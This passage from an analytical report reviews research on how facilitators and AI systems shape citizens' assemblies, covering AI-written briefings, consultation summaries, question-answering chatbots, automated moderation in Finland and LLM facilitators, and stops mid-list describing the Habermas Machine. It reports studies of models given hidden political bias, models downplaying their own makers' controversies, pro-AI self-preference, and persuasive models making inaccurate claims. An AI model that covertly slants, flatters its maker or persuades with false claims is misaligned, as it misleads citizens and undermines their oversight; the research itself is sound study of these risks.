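A more recent experiment in Myanmar found a similar effect with people chosen for their ability to lead. Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, randomly placed union leaders in workers' discussions about an upcoming minimum-wage negotiation. The leaders built consensus around the union's preferred policy. However, they took part as leaders rather than neutral facilitators, and the study found that union leaders tend to have the ability and personality traits to influence others. The experiment is good evidence that one well-placed person can lead a group to agree on a particular answer, but it provides little evidence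 of how an ordinary professional facilitator who is trying to be fair would affect a group.

### Neutral facilitators in Deliberative Polls

Deliberative Polls use professional facilitators, who are told to stay neutral and not to push the group towards consensus. If small-group discussion under these conditions regularly distorted opinion, it should show up across many groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for three such distortions in 21 Deliberative Polls. They had 2,601 cases, each covering one small group's opinions on one issue before and after the event.

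They put each participant's support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three measures for each case:

- *Homogenisation* is the fall in the spread of opinion within the group. If the standard deviation, a measure of how far members typically are from their group's average, falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the score is 0.05.
- *Polarisation* is movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.68 scores 0.08. If it goes to 0.52 instead, it scores −0.08, which Luskin and his colleagues call moderation.
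- *Domination* is movement of the group's average towards the initial views of its more advantaged members: men, the better educated or the better off. If the men in a group start with an average of 0.70 and the whole group moves from 0.60 to 0.68, it scores 0.08.

None of these distortions was routine or strong. Groups became very slightly more uniform, but they also moved slightly away from the extremes and from the views of their advantaged members. This eases the common fear that loud or high-status members will take over a small group and sway everyone else. Neutral facilitation may be one reason they didn't.

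It is much less informative about the facilitators' own influence. If every facilitator favoured more public spending and pushed each group eight points towards it, the shift would count as polarisation in a group that started at 0.60 but as moderation in one that started at 0.40. Across many issues, these shifts could cancel out and leave an average close to zero, even though every group had moved in the direction its facilitator wanted. The measures were designed to detect pressures within groups and can miss a facilitator's influence.

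Luskin and colleagues have a more favourable explanation for the small changes they did find. People's everyday surroundings, including the media they choose and the friends who agree with them, may have pushed some of their opinions to extremes, and considering the arguments carefully would then moderate them. This is plausible but hard to test, because it compares people's actual opinions with the ones they would hold after unlimited information and thought, which nobody can observe. If discussion had made opinions more extreme, the theory could have explained that too, by saying that inattention had kept them too close to the middle.

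Spada and Vreeland suggest that facilitators may be another reason Deliberative Polls produce less polarisation than laboratory experiments. Laboratory groups often become more extreme after discussion, but they usually have no facilitator. Many professional facilitators have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they might discourage sharp disagreement without meaning to. This could reduce polarisation even if the arguments changed nobody's mind. Unlike laboratory groups, Deliberative Polls also have balanced briefings and questions to experts, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to facilitation.

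This preference for agreement may have more influence in a citizens' assembly, because members have to produce joint recommendations and their tables often have to agree on a question or wording first. A facilitator with 10 minutes left and no agreed wording has good reason to steer the table towards the position that the fewest people will object to. That position is often a moderate change to current policy, which may suit a cautious commissioner.

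### How procedure can help one side

Facilitators can also affect a result by enforcing rules that don't mention either option. The Yale experiment also tested one such rule. Some groups, again chosen at random, had an open discussion. In the others, nobody could speak a second time until everyone had had a chance to speak once. Students had up to two minutes for their first turn and one minute for each later turn, and facilitators warned that they would cut people off.

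In the first discussion, the strict rule increased the vote for the unpopular long paper by 17 points, whatever the facilitator said about it. Three speeches in its favour had only a slightly larger effect. On the exam, the estimate was eight points against the popular option, but this could easily be chance. Spada and Vreeland think there may have been too few supporters of the single final for the rule to help. Only ten students in the class preferred it before the exam discussion, so many groups had nobody to argue for it, however fairly the facilitator divided the time.

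If the effect on the papers is real, it probably comes from how the strict rule divides speaking time. In an open discussion, one supporter of the long paper among four opponents may speak briefly and then give up. Under the strict rule, she has as much time for her first turn as anyone else, and her opponents can't use up the discussion before she gets it.

Most guides to good facilitation would recommend giving everyone a turn, so few people would call it steering. But an organiser who expected the commissioner's favourite option to start in the minority would have an extra reason to use the rule, while one who expected it to start with a comfortable majority could choose an open discussion and describe it as more natural. Both choices are easy to defend, as either design for the Irish abortion ballots would have been.

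Other research on neutral facilitation is mixed. Spada and Vreeland describe an experiment in which John Fulwider randomly assigned groups to discuss an issue with or without a moderator. People in the moderated groups were more likely to change their minds. Spada and Vreeland also review a study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak, in which participants thought the process was fairer when a neutral moderator ran it. But when Farrar, Green and others compared active and passive moderators in 2009, they found no robust difference in participants' policy views. The moderators in that experiment did not express opinions, so it is closer than the Yale experiment to how most panels work.

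The way a group prepares for discussion may matter more than how active its facilitator is. *How Deliberation Happens* compares 19 deliberative forums using an index of how well participants reasoned. Reasoning improved in the vast majority of them. Group building, in which participants establish norms for talking and listening, made the biggest difference, particularly on complex subjects. Without group building, telling participants that their conclusions would directly affect policy could make their reasoning worse when the subject was complex.

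Nineteen forums is a small sample for separating the effect of group building from the forums' other differences. Better reasoning also doesn't favour a particular answer, but it may well make a panel harder to steer, because members who are used to questioning one another are more likely to question a facilitator's summary. On a complicated subject, it could be a mistake for organisers short of time to cut the first morning's exercises rather than a speaker.

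### From open advocacy to a quiet lean

At Yale and in Myanmar, people openly argued for one side. A professional facilitator on a citizens' assembly would probably be fired for that, so the bigger worry is a lean that neither the members nor the organisers notice. No experiment described here has measured one. The results for open advocacy are a rough guide, but there are reasons to think the effect of an unnoticed lean could be larger or smaller.

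Spada and Vreeland suspect that their experiment underestimates the effect of biased moderators in many real settings. The students understood the subject and cared about it, which usually makes people harder to persuade. The facilitators had no power over the students' grades, and some facilitators complained that the script left them feeling "paralyzed". By contrast, a local official who runs a meeting about village spending knows more than the participants, can speak freely and may be able to punish people who disagree.

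This is convincing for Porto Alegre, but less so for a well-run panel drawn by lot. The Yale facilitators made three speeches in 15 minutes, the last immediately before the vote. Panel members spend several days hearing from speakers, each other and their families, so a professional facilitator who occasionally calls on one side first would be a small part of what they hear. The students were also young and may have looked up to graduate students, although Spada and Vreeland cite conflicting research on whether age makes people easier to persuade.

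Open advocacy also gives members arguments they can contest. The Yale scripts gave students reasons to examine, so they partly informed the groups, but they were unfair because only one side had the facilitator's support. A facilitator who quietly supports one side offers no argument, which probably makes him less persuasive, but members can't discount his influence because they don't know about it. A student who hears the facilitator praise the long paper can discount the praise because he doesn't have to write it, but if he only asks the long paper's supporters better questions, she has nothing to discount.

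Whether facilitators lean the same way matters more than the likely size of the effect. Suppose a panel of 99 sits at 14 tables, and a facilitator who favours one side can shift the vote at their table by 5 percentage points, about a quarter of the larger Yale effects. One such facilitator would shift about a third of a vote. If all 14 favoured the same side, they would shift about five votes. That would have been enough to change the result of the Irish cannabis ballot, and almost enough to change the vote between repealing and replacing the Eighth Amendment. A lean this small would be very hard to detect from a single panel's results.

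Facilitators can share a bias without coordinating. Spada and Vreeland note that organisers often recruit moderators from local civil society groups that work on a particular issue, such as education. These moderators may be well informed and sincere, and still be more inclined to follow up comments about schools. Professional facilitators are less likely to have a stake in the subject, but they often come from similar backgrounds and have learned the same techniques, and they all take instructions from the same organiser. If one AI system ran every table, even the accidental differences between facilitators would largely disappear, so there would be little chance of their biases cancelling out.

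## What changes when an AI system writes the briefing or answers members' questions?

In the information phase, an organiser can use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft the briefing that all members read, summarise public submissions, or answer members' questions one to one. An advisory board can check a briefing before it goes out, but nobody can check beforehand the answers a model will generate for 99 people who each type their own questions.

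There is little direct evidence on any of these uses. *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, from the University of Bath, describes "interviews" with ChatGPT that test it as a source of briefing materials. No published study appears to have compared what panels decide with and without AI-written material. The best evidence comes from experiments on people who read material or chatted with an AI on their own, and from governments that use AI to analyse consultations.

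### Drafting the briefing

Suppose a city uses an AI model to brief a panel on a congestion charge. Bias can enter the draft at several points. The model's training text may have included far more writing by transport economists than by shopkeepers, so the economists' arguments come up first. The official who writes the instructions may ask for "practical options", and the draft then leaves out free public transport. The same official chooses which reports to upload. When the model reduces 600 pages to ten, it may keep the estimate of cleaner air and cut the paragraph on how uncertain that estimate is.

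A human author makes the same choices, but the advisory board can ask her why she left out a study. If the board asks the model, the model will produce a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with why the study is missing. The board also sees only the finished text, so it can't tell whether an omission came from the model or the official unless the organisers hand over the instructions and the list of uploaded reports.

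The wording of a briefing can favour one side even if the board finds no errors. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several ways a model's text can do this, such as giving one side's arguments more space, burying an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph, or exaggerating minor flaws in the other side's case. A briefing that describes one bankrupt florist in detail and gives the health benefits as a regional average would be slanted against the charge, but a reviewer who checked each claim separately could approve all of it.

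Short AI-written texts can change people's opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries of search results on four publicly debated topics. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its stance than people who saw none did.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some British participants read a 200-word message in which a model argued for a political position. Their figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The Irish briefing papers had much less effect on people who received them at home. However, those papers gave both sides, whereas the messages argued for one and participants answered questions straight after reading them.

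### Summarising what the public sent in

The case for using AI is strongest when there is more material than members can read. Few members of the Irish assembly can have read more than a small fraction of the 12,200 submissions on abortion, but a model could process them all in an afternoon.

The British government already uses a tool called Consult to analyse responses to its consultations. Officials check and refine a list of themes, and the tool sorts each response into them. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores for how well the tool's sorting agreed with that of human reviewers. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when the tool puts a response under the wrong theme or misses one that belongs there. On a call for views about the water industry, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, while human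 reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. In an earlier Scottish consultation with about 2,000 responses, it scored 0.76. Officials there also read every response, and according to Futurescot, the differences between their sorting and the tool's had a negligible impact on the overall ranking of themes.

These results are good, but they are compatible with a serious bias against unusual views. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses make a common argument and 100 make a rare one. The tool classifies all the common ones correctly but assigns half of the rare ones to the common theme. Its F1 score is 0.97 for the common theme and 0.67 for the rare one, an average of 0.82. The ranking of the themes also stays the same, even though the count for the rare argument has fallen from 100 to 50.

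A UK government press release includes the claim that Consult "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent", because individual analysts can no longer project their own ideas onto the responses. Consult probably does make the sorting more consistent. But ten analysts with different preconceptions will make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single tool can make the same mistake in every response. The government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they will always review the themes and the sorting. Officials will probably find it easier to spot a badly named theme than an argument that never became a theme.

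*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined what happens to minority views. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. They also recruited 4,500 people to rate summaries and used the ratings to train a separate model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captures a given opinion.

For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to identify people with unusual reasoning, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost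 no gap, so the size of the minority doesn't explain these differences.

The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.07. The measurement is also imprecise, because the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written that they weren't sure and needed more data, and any summary might score badly on such an opinion. The study compared models with one another, not with civil servants, who may neglect unusual views just as much.

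The models differed least on neutrality, which covers biased language and a balanced stance. Tone is also the easiest quality for a reviewer to judge from a summary alone. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between leaving groups out of a summary and misreporting what they said. A reviewer can detect misreporting by checking the original submission, but finding an omitted argument requires the reading that the summary was meant to spare them.

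A summary can also make the public look more or less divided than it is. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI summaries led readers to see polarised social media threads as balanced. It also cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow. So if an organiser puts all the submissions online next to an AI summary, members can check the summary against them, but few are likely to do so.

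Models also sometimes change the tone of what they summarise. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing of between 14.5 and 16 per cent of the texts they summarised, for example from neutral to negative, and one small model changed 34.5 per cent. The models were already old, so the rates may be lower now. In summaries of news interviews, some changes made the framing more negative and others made it less negative. This would do less harm to a panel than a smaller change that always went in the same direction.

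### Answering members one to one

A member who can ask a model questions privately doesn't have to persuade the others at her table that a question is worth asking, or admit in public that she has forgotten what a carbon tax is. But nobody else hears the answer, so nobody else can correct it if it's misleading. In the Irish question sessions, another speaker could correct a misleading answer in front of everyone. If 99 members each ask a model 30 questions, it will give nearly 3,000 answers that no rival speaker has heard.

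Organisers can limit the sources the model draws on. In a trial by the New Zealand government, an AI assistant answered only from a selection of government websites. Limiting the sources reduces the risk of invented facts and lets reviewers inspect the list, but it also gives whoever compiles the list a good deal of influence. An assistant that used only government websites to brief a panel on a government policy might accurately report every official argument for the policy and leave out most of the criticism.

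An AI system's answer may also depend on how a member asks. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a way to test this by asking models about the same policy with different terms, premises or details about the user. For example, one version of an immigration question stresses pressure on public services, while another stresses economic growth. If a model's answers follow the premise, a member worried about public services and one hopeful about growth could both become more certain of their views. These effects might cancel out in the vote, but the members would find it harder to agree in discussion.

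Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested what happens when the person running an AI system gives it a hidden political bias. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned them to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the versions by adding a hidden instruction to each message.

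In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then asked the model about the topics and gave their opinions again. Four in five first asked what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion, so most were using it much as a panel member would. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version of the model roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal version had no additional effect on those topics because the neutral version had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

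This result suggests that telling a model to be neutral may not solve the problem. The neutral version may have been biased, or an accurate description of an unfamiliar policy may simply have made it more popular. An organiser who saw opinions move after members used a neutral model couldn't tell which explanation was right.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among four services. They submitted an initial allocation, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final one. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for participants whose model leaned against their own party.

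| Participants and version | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The three versions used much the same rhetorical techniques, so a reviewer looking for manipulative language would have found about as much in the neutral version as in the other two. The conservative version put more emphasis on security and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal version emphasised a more equitable society.

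Just over half of the participants who used a slanted version recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias protected them, but this finding is weak because the groups were small and the people who noticed may have differed from those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed somewhat less affected, but this evidence is no stronger.

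### What makes a model persuasive

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 per cent more than a static message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This increased the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one. So somebody who wanted to steer a panel through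 its question-answering system wouldn't need members' personal data or a large budget.

An honest organiser would also tell a model to give members plenty of facts and evidence. The models in the experiment were arguing for a side, so the same instruction wouldn't make a neutral model persuasive. But if a model already leans one way, telling it to be informative may strengthen that lean. It may also make the model less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

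*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who are good at persuading. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, chatted by text with a model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to a chat about a non-political subject, and how many points further the models moved it.

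| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and they stood to win up to £1,000. The models' lead disappeared only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relationship with how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

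### From a private chat to a panel's vote

None of these participants was on a panel. They spent about 10 or 15 minutes with one persuader, heard no opponent, and then gave a private opinion on a survey. A panel member would discuss the model's answers with others who might disagree, and hear from speakers who have a reason to dispute those answers. The models in the persuasion experiments were also instructed to persuade. A model instructed to inform members would probably have a smaller effect.

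The models' advantage over people may also be smaller in a meeting room. The debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words, or 34 words a minute. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute, so an expert can present far more evidence in the same time by speaking than by typing. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that spoken and face-to-face conversation differs from text in other ways too, although they cite studies in which video added little.

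The timing of the vote also matters. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assembly that votes weeks after its members used the model would leave time for some of the effect to fade and for someone to correct a false claim, while members of a weekend panel who vote on the afternoon of the chat would still be under nearly the full effect.

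But if all the members of a panel question the same model and it leans the same way each time, their discussion may strengthen the lean, which is a risk individuals don't face. Members may hear each other repeat what the model told them and take it for independent confirmation. In the 2026 experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among better informed ones (5.4 points). Organisers are most likely to want a model's help on technical subjects, where members are least able to correct it.

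### What AI briefing could improve

Information phases run by people also have serious faults. The Scottish wind farm juries struggled to find witnesses, and a panel with less money might settle for whichever expert lives nearby. The OECD notes that participation processes may not be designed to give everyone an adequate chance to get informed and understand the issues. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) argues that AI can help with limited resources and poor accessibility, provided it doesn't replace democratic judgment.

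Plain language is probably the most immediate benefit. *Lost in Translation* (2025) points out that generative AI can help the public with complex or technical language. A member who reads slowly could get a shorter version of the briefing, and one who speaks Polish at home could get it in Polish. Each version needs its own check, because simplifying "may reduce emissions by 2 to 9 per cent" to "will cut emissions" changes the argument. An advisory board that can't read Polish would have to trust someone else to check the Polish version.

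AI also makes it cheap to write rival briefings. An organiser could ask a model for the strongest accurate case for the congestion charge, the strongest case against it, and the case for an alternative, then give each to a campaigner to correct. Few panels could pay people to write that many drafts. Readers would notice a slant in one briefing more easily if they had the opposing one to compare it with. Researchers could also use the drafts for the experiment on slanted briefings that nobody seems to have run.

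The rival drafts are useful only if the model argues equally well for each side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build these systems could favour one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the model wrote a weak case against the charge, the two briefings would look balanced but wouldn't be. Two drafts from the same model may also leave out the same option, even when they argue for opposite sides.

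### When the panel is deciding about AI

Technology companies have begun to ask panels about their own products. Democracy Technologies describes Meta's work with Stanford University as the first Deliberative Poll that a private company initiated for this purpose. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported on an early forum about AI that it designed with Meta. In November 2025, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States considered how people should use AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Microsoft and PayPal were among the other companies involved. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on a forum about AI glasses and other wearables, where participants discussed data sharing and the roles of government and companies.

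Advisory committees vetted the briefing materials for the 2024 and 2026 forums. The 2026 forum also had a control group, but that can't show whether the briefing was fair. The companies had a commercial interest in participants' answers, and would have had far more influence over them if one of their own models had written the briefing or answered participants' questions. For example, a company that wants light regulation would have trained the system that explains regulation to the panel.

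This conflict of interest has a measurable effect on some models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models from seven AI companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 ways of asking. Some models played down their own maker's controversies compared with those of other companies. The pattern appeared only in statistical tests across many answers, so an advisory board that reads one briefing, or tries a few dozen questions the week before, would have almost no chance of finding it.

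Not every model favours the company that made it. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The question came with a social media post, and the researchers varied which company the post tagged. Tagging OpenAI made no difference to the estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and tagging Google lowered the estimate from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 4 per cent. The question is narrow, but the two models differed, so an organiser can't assume that a test of one company's model applies to another's.

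Using a competitor's model as a precaution should help when the panel is judging one company, although the competitor may have its own reasons to want a harsh verdict. It helps much less when the panel is judging AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on careers, studies and investments usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. When the researchers changed only a job's title to an AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 per cent. A panel deciding whether to subsidise AI training courses could receive inflated figures from every model its organisers tried.

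Telling the model to be fair may not help either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated themselves with positive qualities. In six further studies, the researchers told the models to be "neutral and unbiased", but the bias stayed the same in five and fell slightly in the other. They stress that these results don't imply sentience, and a model's answers can favour AI without the model wanting anything.

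Human experts on AI can have conflicts of interest too, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies that make them. An advisory board can ask who pays a speaker and invite a critic to respond in public. It can just as easily find out which company made a model, but not whether that company's interests affected the model's training.

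## What changes when an AI system moderates or summarises the discussion?

Organisers can also use software in place of the facilitator at each table. The simplest kind queues the people who want to speak, limits their turns and moves the group to the next agenda item. A large language model can contribute to the conversation by prompting a member to explain her view, rephrasing what she said, summarising the discussion or drafting a statement on the group's behalf.

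A language model can steer a discussion in most of the ways a human facilitator can, and it writes faster than any participant. An automated timekeeper can steer far less, because it doesn't comment on what anyone says. Finnish researchers have tested a timekeeper on a large panel drawn by lot. The experiments with language models mostly involve a few strangers typing to each other for several minutes, so they are a weaker guide to what would happen on a real panel.

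### What a timekeeper can influence

Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, describe a video platform that runs discussions without a human moderator. It keeps a queue of speakers, nudges participants and manages the agenda. Organisers can set it up to follow the practices of a Deliberative Poll.

The settings can still favour one side. In the Yale experiment, a rule that gave every student a turn raised the vote for the less popular writing requirement by 17 points. An organiser who allots 40 minutes to the costs of a policy and 15 to its benefits could also sway the result. But anyone can read the time limits and object to them before the panel meets, which they can't do with a facilitator's habits.

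### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

In 2023, researchers invited 30,000 randomly chosen Finns to a Deliberative Poll called the Citizens' Parliament, and 671 took part for a weekend each. A lottery divided them between three settings, according to the event report, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024). An algorithm developed at Stanford University moderated online discussions for 237 people. Another 234 talked online with human facilitators, and 200 met face to face in a Helsinki hotel with the same facilitators. All groups had about ten people, received the same briefing and could question experts.

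Participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel. The table shows average support for each before and after the event, on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures come from a presentation that Jäske (2024), one of the researchers, gave before the team had finished its statistical analysis.

| Initiative | Automated, online | Human, online | Human, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
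| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the vehicle tax on diesel | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |

Opinion moved in the same direction in every setting. Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that it moved slightly further in some settings than others, but that overall the setting did not affect the outcomes. This fairly describes the results on the drug questions, where the automated groups moved slightly further than the online groups with human facilitators.

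The results on fuel differed between formats. Support for keeping prices reasonable fell by 0.4 points in the automated groups, 1.4 in the online groups with human facilitators and 1.8 in the face-to-face groups. On the diesel tax, the automated groups ended mildly in favour of abolishing it and the face-to-face groups mildly against, so a minister who checked only whether the average was above or below 5 would have received opposite advice from the two formats.

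Chance probably doesn't explain the one-point gap between the two online settings on fuel prices. If people's changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 3 points, and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the gap would have a margin of error of about 0.75 points. But this gap is the largest of the four between those settings, so it may well overstate the true difference. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an earlier summary of the project by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, predicted that opinion changes would not differ between the settings. Failing to find a significant difference can confirm that prediction only if the study could have detected any difference large enough to matter.

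Jäske notes that participants found fuel taxation technical and hard to discuss, while the drug questions were easier. Human facilitators may have helped groups work through taxation. The knowledge scores give this some support, since the share of correct answers across all topics rose by 26 percentage points in the online groups with human facilitators and by 20 in the automated groups.

Another possible explanation is that the more than 20 facilitators tended to favour higher fuel taxes and let it show. That would produce the same pattern on fuel in both settings where they worked. The experiment can't rule this out. It also can't separate the effect of the moderator from that of the software, because the online groups with human facilitators used Zoom and the automated groups used a different platform.

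The comparison also provides little evidence about more active facilitation. The researchers trained the human facilitators to stay neutral and to step in only when the discussion dried up or when someone dominated it, stayed silent or was disrespectful. The algorithm had the same job. A facilitator who helps a table in an Irish assembly agree on the wording of a question does much more.

Participants rated the automated moderator least even-handed, although it applied the same rules to everyone. They also felt less heard in its groups and less able to say what they really thought. Even so, over 90 per cent of all participants were satisfied with the event. In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, Herne told Lovio that automated moderation is considerably cheaper. This is likely to matter to a commissioner who would otherwise hire a facilitator for every ten people.

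### When a language model joins in

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested models that take part in the conversation. In their main experiment, 675 people in groups of three discussed by text how to divide real money between charities. Each group had three rounds, each with three different charities and five minutes of discussion. In random order, one round had no facilitator, one had a model that mainly summarised, and one had a model instructed to deal with common problems, such as agreeing too quickly without giving reasons.

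The models did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed how participants divided the money. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less when the model summarised, and 5.5 points less when it followed the list of problems, than in rounds without a facilitator. The larger shift is about a sixth of the roughly 33 points each charity would receive in an equal split.

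Nobody had told the model to disfavour this charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the models turned unusual proposals into starting points for the group by restating them. If one member suggests a split of 70, 20 and 10 while the others are undecided, a summary that repeats those numbers makes them look like the group's working figures. A human facilitator's summary could have the same effect, but the models posted often, with about four messages in each five-minute discussion.

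The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they compared nine charities under two kinds of facilitation, so any of 18 comparisons could have looked striking by chance. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, if the test treated the three members of each group as independent, it overstated the precision, because most groups ended close to agreement. The evidence that Google's Gemini model increased donations to an animal-welfare charity is weaker. It comes from a smaller experiment with 204 people in which every group had a model, so the comparison groups had to come from the main experiment.

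In that smaller experiment, the models had only a short, general instruction to help the group agree, of the kind a busy organiser might write. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote 85 per cent of the words in its discussions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 82 per cent. Limiting how much a model writes may not be enough to stop it from influencing a group. In the main experiment, the version with the list of problems wrote just under half of the words, fewer than the summarising version, but was followed by the larger shift.

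Participants preferred the rounds with a model, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But the model hardly changed how turns were shared among them, and they did not report feeling more heard after those rounds. In Finland, the software that expressed no views was rated the least fair. Members' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a moderator has influenced them.

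The 5.5-point figure can't be applied directly to a citizens' assembly. Participants had only five minutes, which left little time to challenge a summary. Groups that agreed more also had more say over the final donations, so participants had a reason to settle on whatever split the model had just repeated. The experiment had no human facilitators to compare with the model, and a person who summarised as often might have shifted the money just as much.

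### Helping a group to use what it knows

The charity task had no right answer, so the results can't show whether the models made the decisions better or worse. Other researchers have used hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds different facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to choose a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator.

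GPT-4o got members to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active ones. Neither the model nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on the final choice. Members apparently still shared too little of what they knew to overcome the misleading impression each had started with.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result. Groups had to select a candidate, and one choice was correct. The experiment tested two versions of a language model facilitator, and with each version 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with about a third of the groups without one. Each version raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 2.7, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.3. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model can help members pool what they know, but not that it reliably leads to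 a better decision.

A model can also supply arguments that nobody in the group has thought of. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised trials, run in 2024, of a system designed to do this. Groups discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI, and the system broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew that it was an AI. On a panel, such a system could fill a gap in the briefing. But the model would also choose which missing arguments to add, and if it added them for only one side, it would be steering the group, even if all the arguments were good.

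*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment that could separate some of these effects. The design, planned for about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026, varies whether participants use AI to learn about the subject and, independently, whether they use it to combine their viewpoints. It measures changes in attitudes as well as knowledge and trust. The subject is AI in higher education, so a model with a favourable view of AI could influence both what participants learn and how their viewpoints are combined.

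### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for drafting group statements is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in the journal Science in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its creators, explain how it works:

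1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
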